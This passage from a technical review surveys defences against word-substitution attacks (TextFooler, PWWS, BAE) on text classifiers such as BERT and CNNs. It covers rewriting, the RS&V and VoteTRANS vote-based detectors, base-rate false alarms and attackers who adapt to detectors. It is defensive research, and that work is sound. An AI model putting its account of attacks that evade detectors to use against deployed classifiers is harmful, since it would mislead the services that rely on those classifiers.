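Translation was the best method against all three attacks, averaging 77.2%. It can change many words at once, so it does not depend on a single replacement to undo the attack. With random replacement, only 38.0% of the variants had the right label when TextFooler had attacked the CNN on news texts, so a majority vote would often have kept the wrong label.

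Some of these rates leave out texts that the detector missed. On Rotten Tomatoes, the detector caught 68% of the SEAs texts that fooled the CNN, yet the reported repair rate was 76.0%. The repair rate can be higher only if it covers just the detected texts, which would mean that the whole procedure repaired about 52% of the texts that fooled the CNN.

Repair also reduced the harm from false alarms. Of 1,000 news texts that the detector wrongly flagged, the CNN labelled 81.4% correctly after repair, and in a similar test the LSTM labelled 85.2% correctly. Dong and colleagues do not report how many of these texts already had the right label. When an attacker targeted a third model, the average repair rate was only 55.8%.

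### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can also rewrite the whole text before it reaches the classifier. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 to undo TextFooler's changes. They paired the original text with the altered text from every stage of an attack, including unfinished versions. They also paired originals with themselves so that T5 would learn to leave unaltered texts alone. In one example, T5 changed "bushmeat barter" in a news item back to "bushmeat trade".

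The next table shows BERT's accuracy on original texts and the share of attacks that failed, first without the rewriter and then with it.

| Test set | Accuracy on originals | TextFooler failed | PWWS failed | BAE failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4%, 92.0% | 4.8%, 24.0% | 13.4%, 22.9% | 33.9%, 34.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 84.2%, 84.3% | 10.7%, 21.1% | 18.7%, 26.4% | 38.4%, 38.6% |
| AG News | 94.9%, 94.7% | 18.2%, 73.0% | 43.2%, 63.9% | 84.8%, 87.3% |

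The rewriter hardly affected original texts, while CheckHARD lowered BERT's score on SST-2 by 4.1 points. The rewriter's protection against attacks looks far weaker than CheckHARD's, but the tests were different. Gupta and colleagues let each attack query the classifier with the rewriter in place, so the attack could keep trying substitutions until one survived the rewriting. The CheckHARD figures above come from texts that PWWS had altered to fool an unprotected classifier.

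The same rewriter also protected classifiers it had not been trained for. With RoBERTa on SST-2, the share of failed TextFooler attacks rose from 5.0% to 25.1%. On AG News, a rewriter trained only on film reviews raised the share for BERT from 18.2% to 30.8%, well below the 73.0% for one trained on news. Larger rewriters did better. On SST-2, the share of failed attacks, averaged over five attacks, was 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

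Changing the classifier can protect it at least as well as adding a rewriter. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes a method that removes a dominant component from the classifier's internal representation of each text. On SST-2, accuracy under PWWS rose from 13.8% to 36.0%, while accuracy on the original texts fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. The starting figures are close to those for BERT without a rewriter, although the two research groups used different copies of their models.

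Recent work uses general-purpose models that need no training on attacks. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase, summarise or back-translate texts before BERT and RoBERTa classified them. The attacks had reduced accuracy from over 90% to below 20%, and the rewriting recovered a substantial part of the loss. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) asks a language model to clean a text and explain each edit, so the operator can check the edits.

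One of its published examples shows why checking is necessary. The model identified "hate" in the last sentence of a text as an attacker's substitution and replaced it with "love" to make the text coherent. A language model given only the altered text has to infer the writer's opinion from the other sentences. If a reviewer praised most of a film but actually wrote "hate" at the end, the same edit would remove the reviewer's conclusion.

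## Detection by majority vote

CheckHARD flags a text when one word's difference rate exceeds a threshold, which has to be set on validation data. A detector can do without a threshold by combining the predictions for many altered versions of a text and comparing the result with the label predicted for the text itself.

### Randomized Substitution and Vote

Wang, Yifeng and He (2022), in *Detecting textual adversarial examples through randomized substitution and vote*, introduced a detector of this type called RS&V. It has three steps:

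1. RS&V makes k copies of the incoming text and replaces randomly chosen words in each copy with synonyms.
2. It adds up the target model's raw scores for each class over all k copies.
3. It flags the text if the class with the highest total differs from the label of the incoming text.

Wang and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of replacements in which each word influences the others. In the altered review "Cunning, touching trivial film", neither "cunning" nor "trivial" changed the label alone, but the two together did. Random replacements are likely to break up such a combination, even if the detector has no information about which words the attacker changed. This reasoning applies less well to texts with a single changed word, which made up about half of the adversarial SST-2 texts in the CheckHARD experiments. In those texts, the substitute can interact only with unchanged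 words.

The preprint *Randomized Substitution and Vote for Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) used 25 copies of each text and a replacement rate of 60% or 80%. At 60%, about 11 words of a 19-word sentence would change, whereas CheckHARD changes one word at a time. Many listed synonyms are wrong for the context, so a single copy may lose much of its meaning. The method relies on these errors cancelling out over the 25 copies. Wang and colleagues report that on three benchmark datasets RS&V detected adversarial texts better than earlier detectors and kept accuracy high on original texts.

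Despite its name, RS&V adds up the classifier's scores instead of counting labels, so it cannot protect a classifier that returns only labels. The two methods can also give different results. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and RS&V makes five copies. "Negative" leads by 0.2 in three copies, and "positive" leads by 2 in the other two. Counting labels would give "negative" three votes to two, and the review would pass. Adding the scores puts "positive" ahead by 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so RS&V flags the review.

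*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) describes a related defence that classifies several randomly masked copies of a text and takes a majority vote. But its tests under attack used an average of raw scores instead of the vote. The averaged version raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 58.7%, but this does not show how well the vote would have worked.

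*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) adapts RS&V to images by adding random noise instead of substituting synonyms. According to the paper, the amount of noise has to suit the problem. The paper's own method recovers the correct label by attacking a suspicious input again. It uses gradients to lower the model's confidence in the current label until the label changes, so nobody has to choose the strength of the change in advance. The method assumes that the input is adversarial, so it needs a separate detector.

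### VoteTRANS step by step

VoteTRANS takes its votes from hard labels, and like CheckHARD it replaces one word at a time. Nguyen-Son and colleagues call it the first detector to handle various attacks without training, although RS&V needs no extra training either. The procedure is as follows:

1. The target model gives the incoming text a label, Y.
2. The auxiliary attack scores the importance of each word, and VoteTRANS sorts the words from most to least important.
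3. VoteTRANS keeps a share α (alpha) of the words from the top of the list. By default it keeps all of them.
4. For the next word on the list, it builds a transformation set from the auxiliary attack's substitutes and drops the versions that break the attack's constraints.
5. The target model and any support models label the remaining versions, and each label counts as one vote.
6. VoteTRANS flags the text if another class has more votes than Y or the same number. Otherwise it moves on to the next word.

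A text passes as original only if Y wins outright for every word tested.

In the published example, PWWS changed an AG News text to "a project to tryout radiocommunication public transport". The CNN labels the changed text business, while the support model, RoBERTa, labels it science and technology. When VoteTRANS replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" and then with "wireless", both models predict science and technology for both versions. The vote is four to none against "business", so VoteTRANS flags the text.

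When "plan" and "task" replace "project", the CNN still predicts business both times and RoBERTa predicts science and technology both times. The vote is tied, so if VoteTRANS tested "project" first, it would flag the text there, even though the attack never changed that word.

### Majority vote and the difference rate

With two classes, the vote is equivalent to a fixed threshold of 0.5. If a share R of the labels differs from Y, the other 1 − R match it. Y has a majority only if R < 0.5, so VoteTRANS flags the text whenever R ≥ 0.5 for at least one word.

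With more classes, the labels that differ from Y may be divided among several rivals. Let s_c be the share of votes for a rival class c. VoteTRANS flags the text if

max s_c ≥ 1 − R

This condition never holds when R is below 0.5, because no rival's share can exceed R. With K classes, the K − 1 rivals share R between them, so at least one has R/(K − 1) or more. The condition therefore always holds once R reaches (K − 1)/K. With four classes, that threshold is 0.75, and between 0.5 and 0.75 the result depends on how the votes are split among the rivals.

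The following invented counts are for a news text labelled business, with five versions of one word and two classifiers, which makes ten votes.

| Business | Science and technology | World | Sports | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Business wins, so VoteTRANS tests the next word |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Tie, so VoteTRANS flags the text |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Business loses, so VoteTRANS flags the text |

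A threshold of 0.5 on R would have flagged the text in all three cases. The vote requires the changed labels to agree to some extent, which makes sense if replacing a perturbed word tends to restore the original label.

The cut-off follows from the count, so VoteTRANS needs no adversarial texts or validation data to set it, but an operator cannot raise it to reduce false alarms. In the invented counts for the unaltered review "A warm, funny, engaging film", three of five substitutes for "engaging" changed the CNN's label. CheckHARD passed the review at a threshold of 0.6, but VoteTRANS would flag it using the CNN alone.

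### Ties and the number of support models

With two classes and one support model, each classifier has half the votes, so a stable disagreement between the two is enough to raise an alarm, even on an original text that one of them misclassifies. The same is true of CheckHARD at a threshold near 0.5. With two support models, each classifier has a third of the votes, so a single dissenting classifier cannot cause a tie.

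The results with different support models are consistent with this explanation. These tests used PWWS both to attack the CNN on AG News and as the auxiliary attack. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published F1 scores and true positive rates, assuming equal numbers of original and adversarial texts.

| Support | F1 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
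| None | 95.2% | 94.8% | 4.4% |
| LSTM | 95.9% | 98.8% | 7.2% |
| RoBERTa | 96.5% | 99.2% | 6.4% |
| BERT | 97.5% | 100.0% | 5.2% |
| LSTM and RoBERTa | 97.4% | 98.4% | 3.6% |
| BERT and ALBERT | 98.4% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT | 98.4% | 99.2% | 2.4% |

Adding a second support model cut false alarms by roughly half or more, with little loss in detection. The difference between 6.4% and 3.6% is only seven of the 250 original texts tested, but the other pairs of support models also had low false positive rates. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can add classifiers, but this requires more queries.

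Support from RoBERTa raised VoteTRANS's F1 by only 1.3 points on these news texts, whereas support raised CheckHARD's F1 by 9.7 points on SST-2 sentences. Even without support, VoteTRANS scored 4.1 points higher than WDR, the detector trained on changes in confidence, which scored 91.1%.

### Why the word order affects only speed

With PWWS as the auxiliary attack, the second step of VoteTRANS ranks the words by confidence scores so that it can test important words first and sooner find a word that fails the vote. The order does not affect the decision when VoteTRANS tests every word, because it flags a text if at least one word fails. If the target model returns only labels, VoteTRANS can therefore test the words in any order and reach the same decision.

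The order in which VoteTRANS tests words matters if it tests only some of them. In Nguyen-Son and colleagues' experiment on IMDB, without support, importance scores gave better results than random scores at every value of α, especially small values. An operator who has only hard labels therefore loses accuracy by testing fewer words.

Testing more words does not always improve detection. With the CNN as the target model and RoBERTa as support, testing the most important 10% of the words in IMDB reviews gave an F1 of 96.6%. Testing all of them raised the true positive rate from 97.6% to 98.8% but lowered the F1 to 95.4%, which implies that the false positive rate rose from about 4% to 8%. Long reviews have more words that can each cause a false alarm. On the shorter AG News texts, testing all the words gave a higher F1 (96.5%) than testing the top 12%, or about five per text (93.9%).

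### Comparison with WDR and FGWS

The main experiment compared VoteTRANS with WDR and with FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones, across 14 combinations of target model, dataset and attack. Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained both of these other methods on a single combination, PWWS against DistilBERT on IMDB. VoteTRANS used RoBERTa as its support model, except on Yelp, where it used ALBERT. The table gives F1 scores, first with the actual attack as the auxiliary attack and then with PWWS as the auxiliary attack in every test.

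| Test set | Target model | Attack | FGWS | WDR | VoteTRANS, same attack | VoteTRANS, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | DistilBERT | PWWS | 89.5% | 92.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| IMDB | LSTM | PWWS | 80.0% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| IMDB | CNN | PWWS | 86.3% | 84.3% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| IMDB | BERT | PWWS | 89.8% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | TextFooler | 86.0% | 94.2% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
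| IMDB | DistilBERT | IGA | 83.8% | 88.5% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | BAE | 65.6% | 88.0% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | BERT | PWWS | 91.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Yelp | BERT | TextFooler | 90.5% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| AG News | DistilBERT | PWWS | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| AG News | DistilBERT | BAE | 55.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | PWWS | 78.9% | 74.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
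| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | IGA | 68.1% | 70.4% | 86.9% | 80.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | BAE | 29.4% | 68.5% | 79.1% | 65.5% |
| Average | | | 77.5% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |

The published average of 93.0% is for a defender who knows which attack to expect. WDR and FGWS were tuned only on PWWS, so the last column is a fairer comparison. The average for that column, calculated from the individual scores, is still 6 points higher than WDR's.

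WDR came closer to VoteTRANS when its training data matched the test. On the combination that supplied its training texts, it was 4.8 points behind. In a second experiment, Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained WDR on AG News, and its score against PWWS on DistilBERT rose to 93.6%, 1.7 points behind VoteTRANS. Against BAE on the same dataset, WDR scored 86.4% and VoteTRANS 85.8%. Part of VoteTRANS's average advantage therefore reflects how poorly a trained detector transfers to new conditions. VoteTRANS avoids this problem, but it used a second classifier in all 14 tests, which its rivals did not.

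These scores are hard to compare with CheckHARD's because the original texts were selected differently. Nguyen-Son and colleagues followed the design of the WDR experiments and paired each adversarial text with its own original. Attacks normally skip texts that the target model already misclassifies, so the originals in these tests were probably all correctly classified. The CheckHARD experiments included misclassified originals, which tend to cause false alarms. Against PWWS with a CNN on IMDB, VoteTRANS scored 95.4% and CheckHARD 91.6%, but the CNN in the CheckHARD test had misclassified about 14% of the originals. Those misclassified originals alone could explain the gap, and Nguyen-Son and colleagues report no comparison of the vote with CheckHARD's threshold on the same texts.

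### Short reviews attacked by BAE

BAE's changes to Rotten Tomatoes sentences were the hardest to detect. VoteTRANS had an F1 of 79.1% when it used BAE's own substitutes and 65.5% when it used those of PWWS. With the PWWS substitutes, it caught 60.8% of the adversarial sentences and, by calculation, wrongly flagged about a quarter of the originals. WDR had a slightly higher F1, 68.5%, but its figures imply that it flagged more than half of the originals. Flagging every text in a balanced test would give an F1 of 66.7%, so neither WDR nor VoteTRANS with PWWS substitutes would be much use to an operator against these changes.

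Nguyen-Son and colleagues attribute the difficulty to BAE's context-dependent choice of words. Substitutions from WordNet often cannot reverse such a choice, and a short sentence has little other evidence to restore the original label. BAE may also have changed the opinion expressed in some of the missed sentences. With PWWS as the auxiliary attack, VoteTRANS still scored 96.3% against BAE on IMDB reviews.

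Nguyen-Son and colleagues suggest that people recheck texts with an abnormal voting ratio, because short adversarial texts are often easy to recognise as unnatural. This advice has limited support, since readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected only about half of the texts BAE generated.

### Unknown attacks

Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested VoteTRANS against an unexpected attack by using PWWS to attack the CNN on AG News and giving VoteTRANS auxiliary attacks other than PWWS.

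| Auxiliary attack | What it changes | F1 without support | F1 with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (same as the actual attack) | Words | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 94.6% | 96.5% |
| BAE | Words | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Pruthi | Characters | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Input-Reduction | Deletes words | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| TextFooler | Words | 91.1% | 96.5% |
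| Kuleshov | Words | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| IGA | Words | 90.1% | 95.7% |
| Faster Alzantot | Words | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| A2T | Words | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| PSO | Words | 88.1% | 96.1% |
| Checklist | Names, places and numbers | 41.4% | 83.9% |

Using the wrong auxiliary attack hurt detection far less than in the CheckHARD experiments, where mismatched versions without support scored between 66.7% and 73.1% on SST-2. Longer texts and the exclusion of misclassified originals probably helped. Checklist is the exception, presumably because it has no substitutes for most of the words that PWWS changes.

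Attacks that misspell or delete words again made better auxiliaries than most attacks that replace words. This supports the idea that a detector can work by removing the perturbed word's influence, without restoring the original word. The clearest case is Input-Reduction, which deletes words. Deletion produces only one version per word, so without support VoteTRANS checks whether deleting any single word changes the label. This check uses no training or confidence scores, and it scored 93.8%, compared with 91.1% for WDR in the same test.

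Adding RoBERTa as a supporting classifier improved the result for every auxiliary attack except Input-Reduction. Input-Reduction produces only one version per word, so two classifiers give only two votes, and a changed label from either one produces at least a tie. With this attack and RoBERTa's support, VoteTRANS caught every adversarial text but wrongly flagged about 16% of the originals, compared with 10% without support.

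### Character-level attacks

Nguyen-Son and colleagues also tested attacks that alter characters, using the actual attack as the auxiliary attack and a CNN as the target model.

| Attack | AG News, no support | AG News, RoBERTa | IMDB, no support | IMDB, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| TextBugger | 92.7% | 96.1% | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Pruthi | 66.4% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 82.0% |

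VoteTRANS did well against DeepWordBug and TextBugger. Its F1 was low against Pruthi, which imitates typing errors. With RoBERTa as a supporting model, it still detected 98.0% of the adversarial AG News texts, so the low F1 must come from false alarms. If this test used equal numbers of original and adversarial texts, as the others did, VoteTRANS wrongly flagged about 46% of the original texts.

Pruthi's substitution rules alone do not explain why VoteTRANS flagged about 54% of the originals in the Pruthi test. When it used the same rules without support to detect PWWS, it flagged only about 8%. A more likely cause is that the test pairs each adversarial text with its own original. If the Pruthi attack succeeds mainly on texts whose label a typing error can change, then small changes can also easily change the labels of the originals in the test.

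### VoteTRANS and later detectors

Zhu and colleagues retested WDR and FGWS but did not test the accuracy of VoteTRANS. Four of their tests use the same target model (BERT), dataset and attack as experiments in the VoteTRANS paper, so VoteTRANS can be roughly compared with their own detector, RTD-Guard. For the WDR scores taken from the VoteTRANS paper, WDR was trained on AG News in the first row and on IMDB in the others.

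| Test | FGWS, VoteTRANS paper | FGWS, Zhu | WDR, VoteTRANS paper | WDR, Zhu | VoteTRANS | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 88.7% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 89.8% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 97.4% | 93.0% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 91.2% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 92.7% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 90.5% | 87.3% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 97.4% | 95.8% |

The two sets of scores for FGWS and WDR differ by at most 3.3 points, so the VoteTRANS paper does not seem to have understated how well those methods perform. VoteTRANS scores the same as RTD-Guard on AG News and 1.6 to 4.4 points higher on the long reviews. Differences of that size could come from the choice of texts, since the VoteTRANS tests used 500 texts each and Zhu and colleagues used thousands. VoteTRANS also used a second classifier, while RTD-Guard used confidence scores and the ELECTRA discriminator.

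## False alarms, informed attackers and cost

Most of the detector scores in the previous sections come from tests with about as many adversarial texts as original ones. A classifier in everyday use probably receives far more originals, and false alarms can then outnumber the attacks the detector catches.

### When attacks are rare

The following formula gives precision, the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, for any rate of attacks:

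precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. When PWWS attacked the CNN on SST-2, CheckHARD had a T of 89.2% and an F of 12.5%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 incoming texts.

| Adversarial texts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 44,600 | 6,250 | 87.7% |
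| 1 in 10 | 8,920 | 11,250 | 44.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 892 | 12,375 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89 | 12,488 | 0.7% |

If one text in 100 is adversarial, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%, with no drop in the detection rate, for half of the alarms to be real. If one in 1,000 is adversarial, it would have to fall to 0.09%. The CheckHARD and VoteTRANS papers do not estimate how common attacks are. An operator could improve precision by checking only texts from new or suspicious accounts, if attacks are more common there.

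*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten pitfalls widespread in security research, even in papers at top conferences. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists base-rate neglect, the failure to account for how rare attacks are, as one of the ten.

VoteTRANS had fewer false alarms in its best configuration, which used BERT and ALBERT as support models. It caught 98.4% of the adversarial texts PWWS made from AG News and, by calculation, flagged 1.6% of the originals. If one text in 100 were adversarial, its precision would be 38%. But the 1.6% is only four of the 250 originals tested, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 4%, so the precision could be from about 20% to 70%. The test probably also left out misclassified originals.

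Detectors that use confidence scores have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues report true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10%, which they call a low false-alarm constraint. At that setting, RTD-Guard caught 98.1% of the AG News texts that PWWS had altered, but only 9% of its alarms would be real if one text in 100 were adversarial.

Researchers who detect machine-written text sometimes use stricter limits on false alarms. *DWT-Fusion* (2026) reports results at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. On one collection of texts, a vote among detectors caught 94.3% of machine-written texts at the 1% limit and 48.4% at the 0.1% limit. On another collection, it caught about 1% at the 1% limit, no better than flagging texts at random. A detector that does well at a 10% false positive rate therefore may not be useful at 1%.

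Some false alarms are useful because they fall on texts that the classifier mislabelled without an attack. With the CNN on SST-2, CheckHARD's correction fixed the labels of at least 6.4% of the original sentences, but with BERT it reversed more correct labels than incorrect ones.

Asking people to check the flagged texts would not solve the problem either. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected 60.3% of altered texts and 21.4% of originals. If reviewers with the same error rates checked the 12,577 texts flagged in the last row of the table, they would confirm about 54 of the 89 attacks and, wrongly, about 2,680 originals. Only 2% of the texts they confirmed would be attacks. At 30 seconds per text, the review would take about 105 hours.

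### More words, more chances of a false alarm

CheckHARD and VoteTRANS flag a text as soon as any one word fails their test, so each extra word is another chance of a false alarm. If every word in an original text had the same chance q of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm in a text of n words would be

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 0.1%, this is 1.9% for a 19-word sentence, 3.8% for a 39-word news item and 21% for a 236-word review.

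Real reviews are less fragile than the formula suggests, partly because they express the same opinion many times. The next table shows VoteTRANS's results on IMDB reviews as Nguyen-Son and colleagues varied the share of words it tested, starting with the most important. The adversarial reviews came from a PWWS attack on the CNN, and RoBERTa was the support model. The counts are calculated from the published F1 scores and true positive rates, assuming 250 adversarial and 250 original reviews.

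| Words tested | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 | Precision if 1 text in 100 is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3% (about 7) | 204 | 4 | 89.1% | 34% |
| Top 5% (about 12) | 231 | 7 | 94.7% | 25% |
| Top 10% (about 24) | 244 | 11 | 96.6% | 18% |
| All (about 242) | 247 | 21 | 95.4% | 11% |

F1 fell from 96.6% to 95.4% because testing the remaining 90% of the words caught only three more attacks but added ten false alarms. After the top 10% had been tested, only six attacks were left to find, while 239 original texts each still had about 218 untested words that could trigger a false alarm.

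The important words were much more likely than the others to cause false alarms. The first 24 words caused 11, and the other 218 caused 10. If all the words had been as risky as the first 24, VoteTRANS would have flagged about 36% of the originals instead of 8.4%.

The best setting also depends on how rare attacks are. Testing 10% of the words gave the highest F1 on the balanced test. If one text in 100 were adversarial, testing 3% would give almost twice the precision, but VoteTRANS would miss 18% of the attacks instead of 2%. An operator can't raise the threshold of a majority vote, so testing fewer words is one of the few ways to reduce VoteTRANS's false alarms.

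Testing every word helped more on the shorter AG News texts. Testing all the words instead of only the top 12% raised the number of attacks caught from 229 to 248, and false alarms from 9 to 16.

### Attackers who face the detector

Most published results concern texts altered to fool an unprotected classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector would instead look for a text that both fools the classifier and evades the detector. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested this by running PWWS against the CNN with a detector in place. The table compares the CNN's accuracy on SST-2 in this test with its accuracy on texts that PWWS had altered when no detector was in place.

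| Protection | Original texts | Attacker doesn't face the detector | Attacker faces the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 4.5% | – |
| FGWS | 76.3% | 65.5% | 15.2% |
| CheckHARD | 88.3% | 95.6% | 37.0% |

When the attack ran against the protected classifier, CheckHARD kept more than twice as much accuracy as FGWS, but its accuracy still fell by 58.6 points. These accuracies probably count the corrected labels. If so, PWWS succeeded on about 58% of the texts that CheckHARD classified correctly before the attack, compared with 80% for FGWS.

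The corresponding test of VoteTRANS counted how often PWWS fooled both the CNN and the detector.

| Protection | Attack success, AG News | Attack success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| WDR | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| VoteTRANS | 0.4% | 4.3% |

These results look far better than CheckHARD's, but VoteTRANS only has to flag the altered text, while CheckHARD's accuracy figure apparently requires the right label. The texts were also longer than SST-2 sentences. Attack success rates are also hard to interpret without a false positive rate, because a detector that flagged every text would reduce attack success to zero. In its ordinary tests with RoBERTa as support, VoteTRANS wrongly flagged about 6% of original AG News texts and 8% of original IMDB reviews.

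PWWS is a weak test of the combined system because its designers built it to fool a classifier alone, and its greedy search never revisits a choice. When the search fails, a text that fools the system may still exist.

Comparison with the ordinary tests suggests that PWWS gained little from adapting to the detector. On AG News, WDR missed 8.8% of the texts that PWWS had altered to fool the unprotected CNN. If PWWS fooled the CNN 88.8% of the time, the attack would therefore succeed about 7.8% of the time without adapting. The measured rate with adaptation was lower, at 5.2%. For VoteTRANS, the same calculation gives 0.7%, compared with a measured 0.4%. PWWS did somewhat better on IMDB, where it succeeded against VoteTRANS 4.3% of the time, compared with a calculated 1.2%.

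*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out that an evaluation against an adversary who adapts is meaningful only if it is designed for that purpose. Using other standard attacks would only partly help, because the TextAttack library, according to *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, offers limited support for attack methods published after 2021. The 0.4% and 4.3% are therefore evidence about PWWS, and a more capable attacker could succeed much more often.

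### Predictions and seconds per text

In the worst case, a label-change detector needs

N × M × K

predictions, where N is the number of words, M is the average number of substitutes per word and K is the number of classifiers. With PWWS's substitutes and one support model, an average AG News text has 42.6 words and 10.7 substitutes per word, which gives about 910 predictions. An average IMDB review has 241.9 words and needs about 5,170.

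VoteTRANS needs fewer predictions because it discards substitutes that break the attack's constraints and stops at the first word that fails the vote. Nguyen-Son and colleagues measured averages of 216 predictions per AG News text and 1,151 per IMDB review. Testing only the top 12% of words on AG News and the top 5% on IMDB reduced the averages to 32 and 61.

The lower figures can't include the predictions needed to rank the words. PWWS needs at least one per word, or about 43 for an average AG News text. With ranking included, the totals would be at least 75 predictions for AG News and 303 for IMDB.

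The published running times separate adversarial texts from originals. All of these tests used PWWS against a CNN.

| Detector | Test set | Seconds per adversarial text | Seconds per original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckHARD | SST-2 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| CheckHARD with RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.376 | 1.006 |
| CheckHARD | IMDB | 1.381 | 3.146 |
| CheckHARD with RoBERTa | IMDB | 4.877 | 17.037 |
| VoteTRANS | AG News | 0.03 | 0.13 |
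| VoteTRANS with RoBERTa | AG News | 0.15 | 2.69 |
| VoteTRANS | IMDB | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| VoteTRANS with RoBERTa | IMDB | 0.37 | 17.52 |

The two papers' times are not directly comparable, because the PWWS attack itself took 4.3 seconds per IMDB review in the CheckHARD tests and 26.4 seconds in the VoteTRANS tests. In both papers, original texts take longer to check than adversarial ones because the detector has to test every word before it can pass them. The published overall averages, such as 11.4 seconds for CheckHARD with RoBERTa on IMDB, are based on a mix in which about half of the texts are adversarial. If nearly all the reviews were originals, the average would be close to 17 seconds, and a machine like the one used in the test could process about 5,000 reviews a day.

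Adding RoBERTa as a support model makes VoteTRANS more accurate. It also speeds up VoteTRANS on adversarial IMDB reviews, because RoBERTa's disagreement with the CNN often ends the vote at an early word. On original reviews, it makes VoteTRANS about five times slower, so RoBERTa accounts for most of the running time on ordinary traffic.

With RoBERTa as the support model, Nguyen-Son and colleagues sped up CheckHARD by testing only a random share of the words. On SST-2, testing 30% of the words made it 3.9 times faster, at an average of about 0.19 seconds, but lowered F1 by 6.9 points. On IMDB, testing 3% made it 39.2 times faster, at an average of about 0.29 seconds, and lowered F1 by 5.9 points.

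An operator can also shorten the wait by having the classifiers label all the altered versions in parallel. This doesn't reduce the total number of predictions and may increase it, because a detector that sends every version at once can't stop early.

RTD-Guard, which masks suspicious words and measures the change in confidence, needs only two queries to the target model and one pass through its own language model. Zhu and colleagues timed it at 35.3 seconds for 2,444 AG News texts, compared with 384.1 seconds for WDR. They judged that VoteTRANS needed too many queries to include in their accuracy comparison.

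In their timings, BERT took 8.9 seconds to label all 2,444 texts once. At 216 predictions per text, VoteTRANS would need roughly 32 minutes for the same texts if its support model were as fast as BERT, which is about 55 times as long as RTD-Guard. The difference matters for a busy service, but a comparison on a random sample of 500 news texts would have taken less than seven minutes.

### Large language models as classifiers

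*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes classification by a large language model as ŷ = f(S; P), where S is the text, P the instruction and ŷ the model's answer. The answer is a hard label, so a label-change detector could replace words in S, leave P unchanged and compare the answers.

No published experiment appears to have tested this. The CheckHARD and VoteTRANS experiments used only small classifiers, as did Tuck and Verma in 2025. Zhu and colleagues mention large language models only as future work.

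The closest experiment tests a defence that uses similar votes, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). A language model first removes the less important words from a text. CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced, mostly by WordNet synonyms, and groups the copies by meaning. The model labels the copies in the largest group, and the majority label becomes the prediction. CluCERT does not detect attacks, because it never compares this label with the one for the unaltered input.

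The size of the majority determines how many words an attacker could change without changing the voted label, with 95% confidence under the method's assumptions. With ChatGPT-3.5, the average was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News. In a separate test on Vicuna, a smaller open model, TextBugger still succeeded against the defence on 41.3% of SST-2 texts and 29.8% of AG News texts. Wang and colleagues do not report TextBugger's success rate against Vicuna without the defence, so it is unclear how much the defence helped.

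The number of calls VoteTRANS would make to a large language model as the target model can be estimated from its published figures. With one support model, it makes 216 predictions per AG News text, and half of them, about 108, are calls to the target model. An IMDB review takes about 576 such calls. These averages assume that half of the texts are adversarial. If the number of predictions rises in proportion to running time, an original news text would need about 205 calls and an original review about 1,130.

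Each call includes the whole text, so checking one 242-word review would require the language model to process roughly 270,000 words, plus the instruction each time. Using a small classifier for support would not reduce this, because the language model would still have to label every version.

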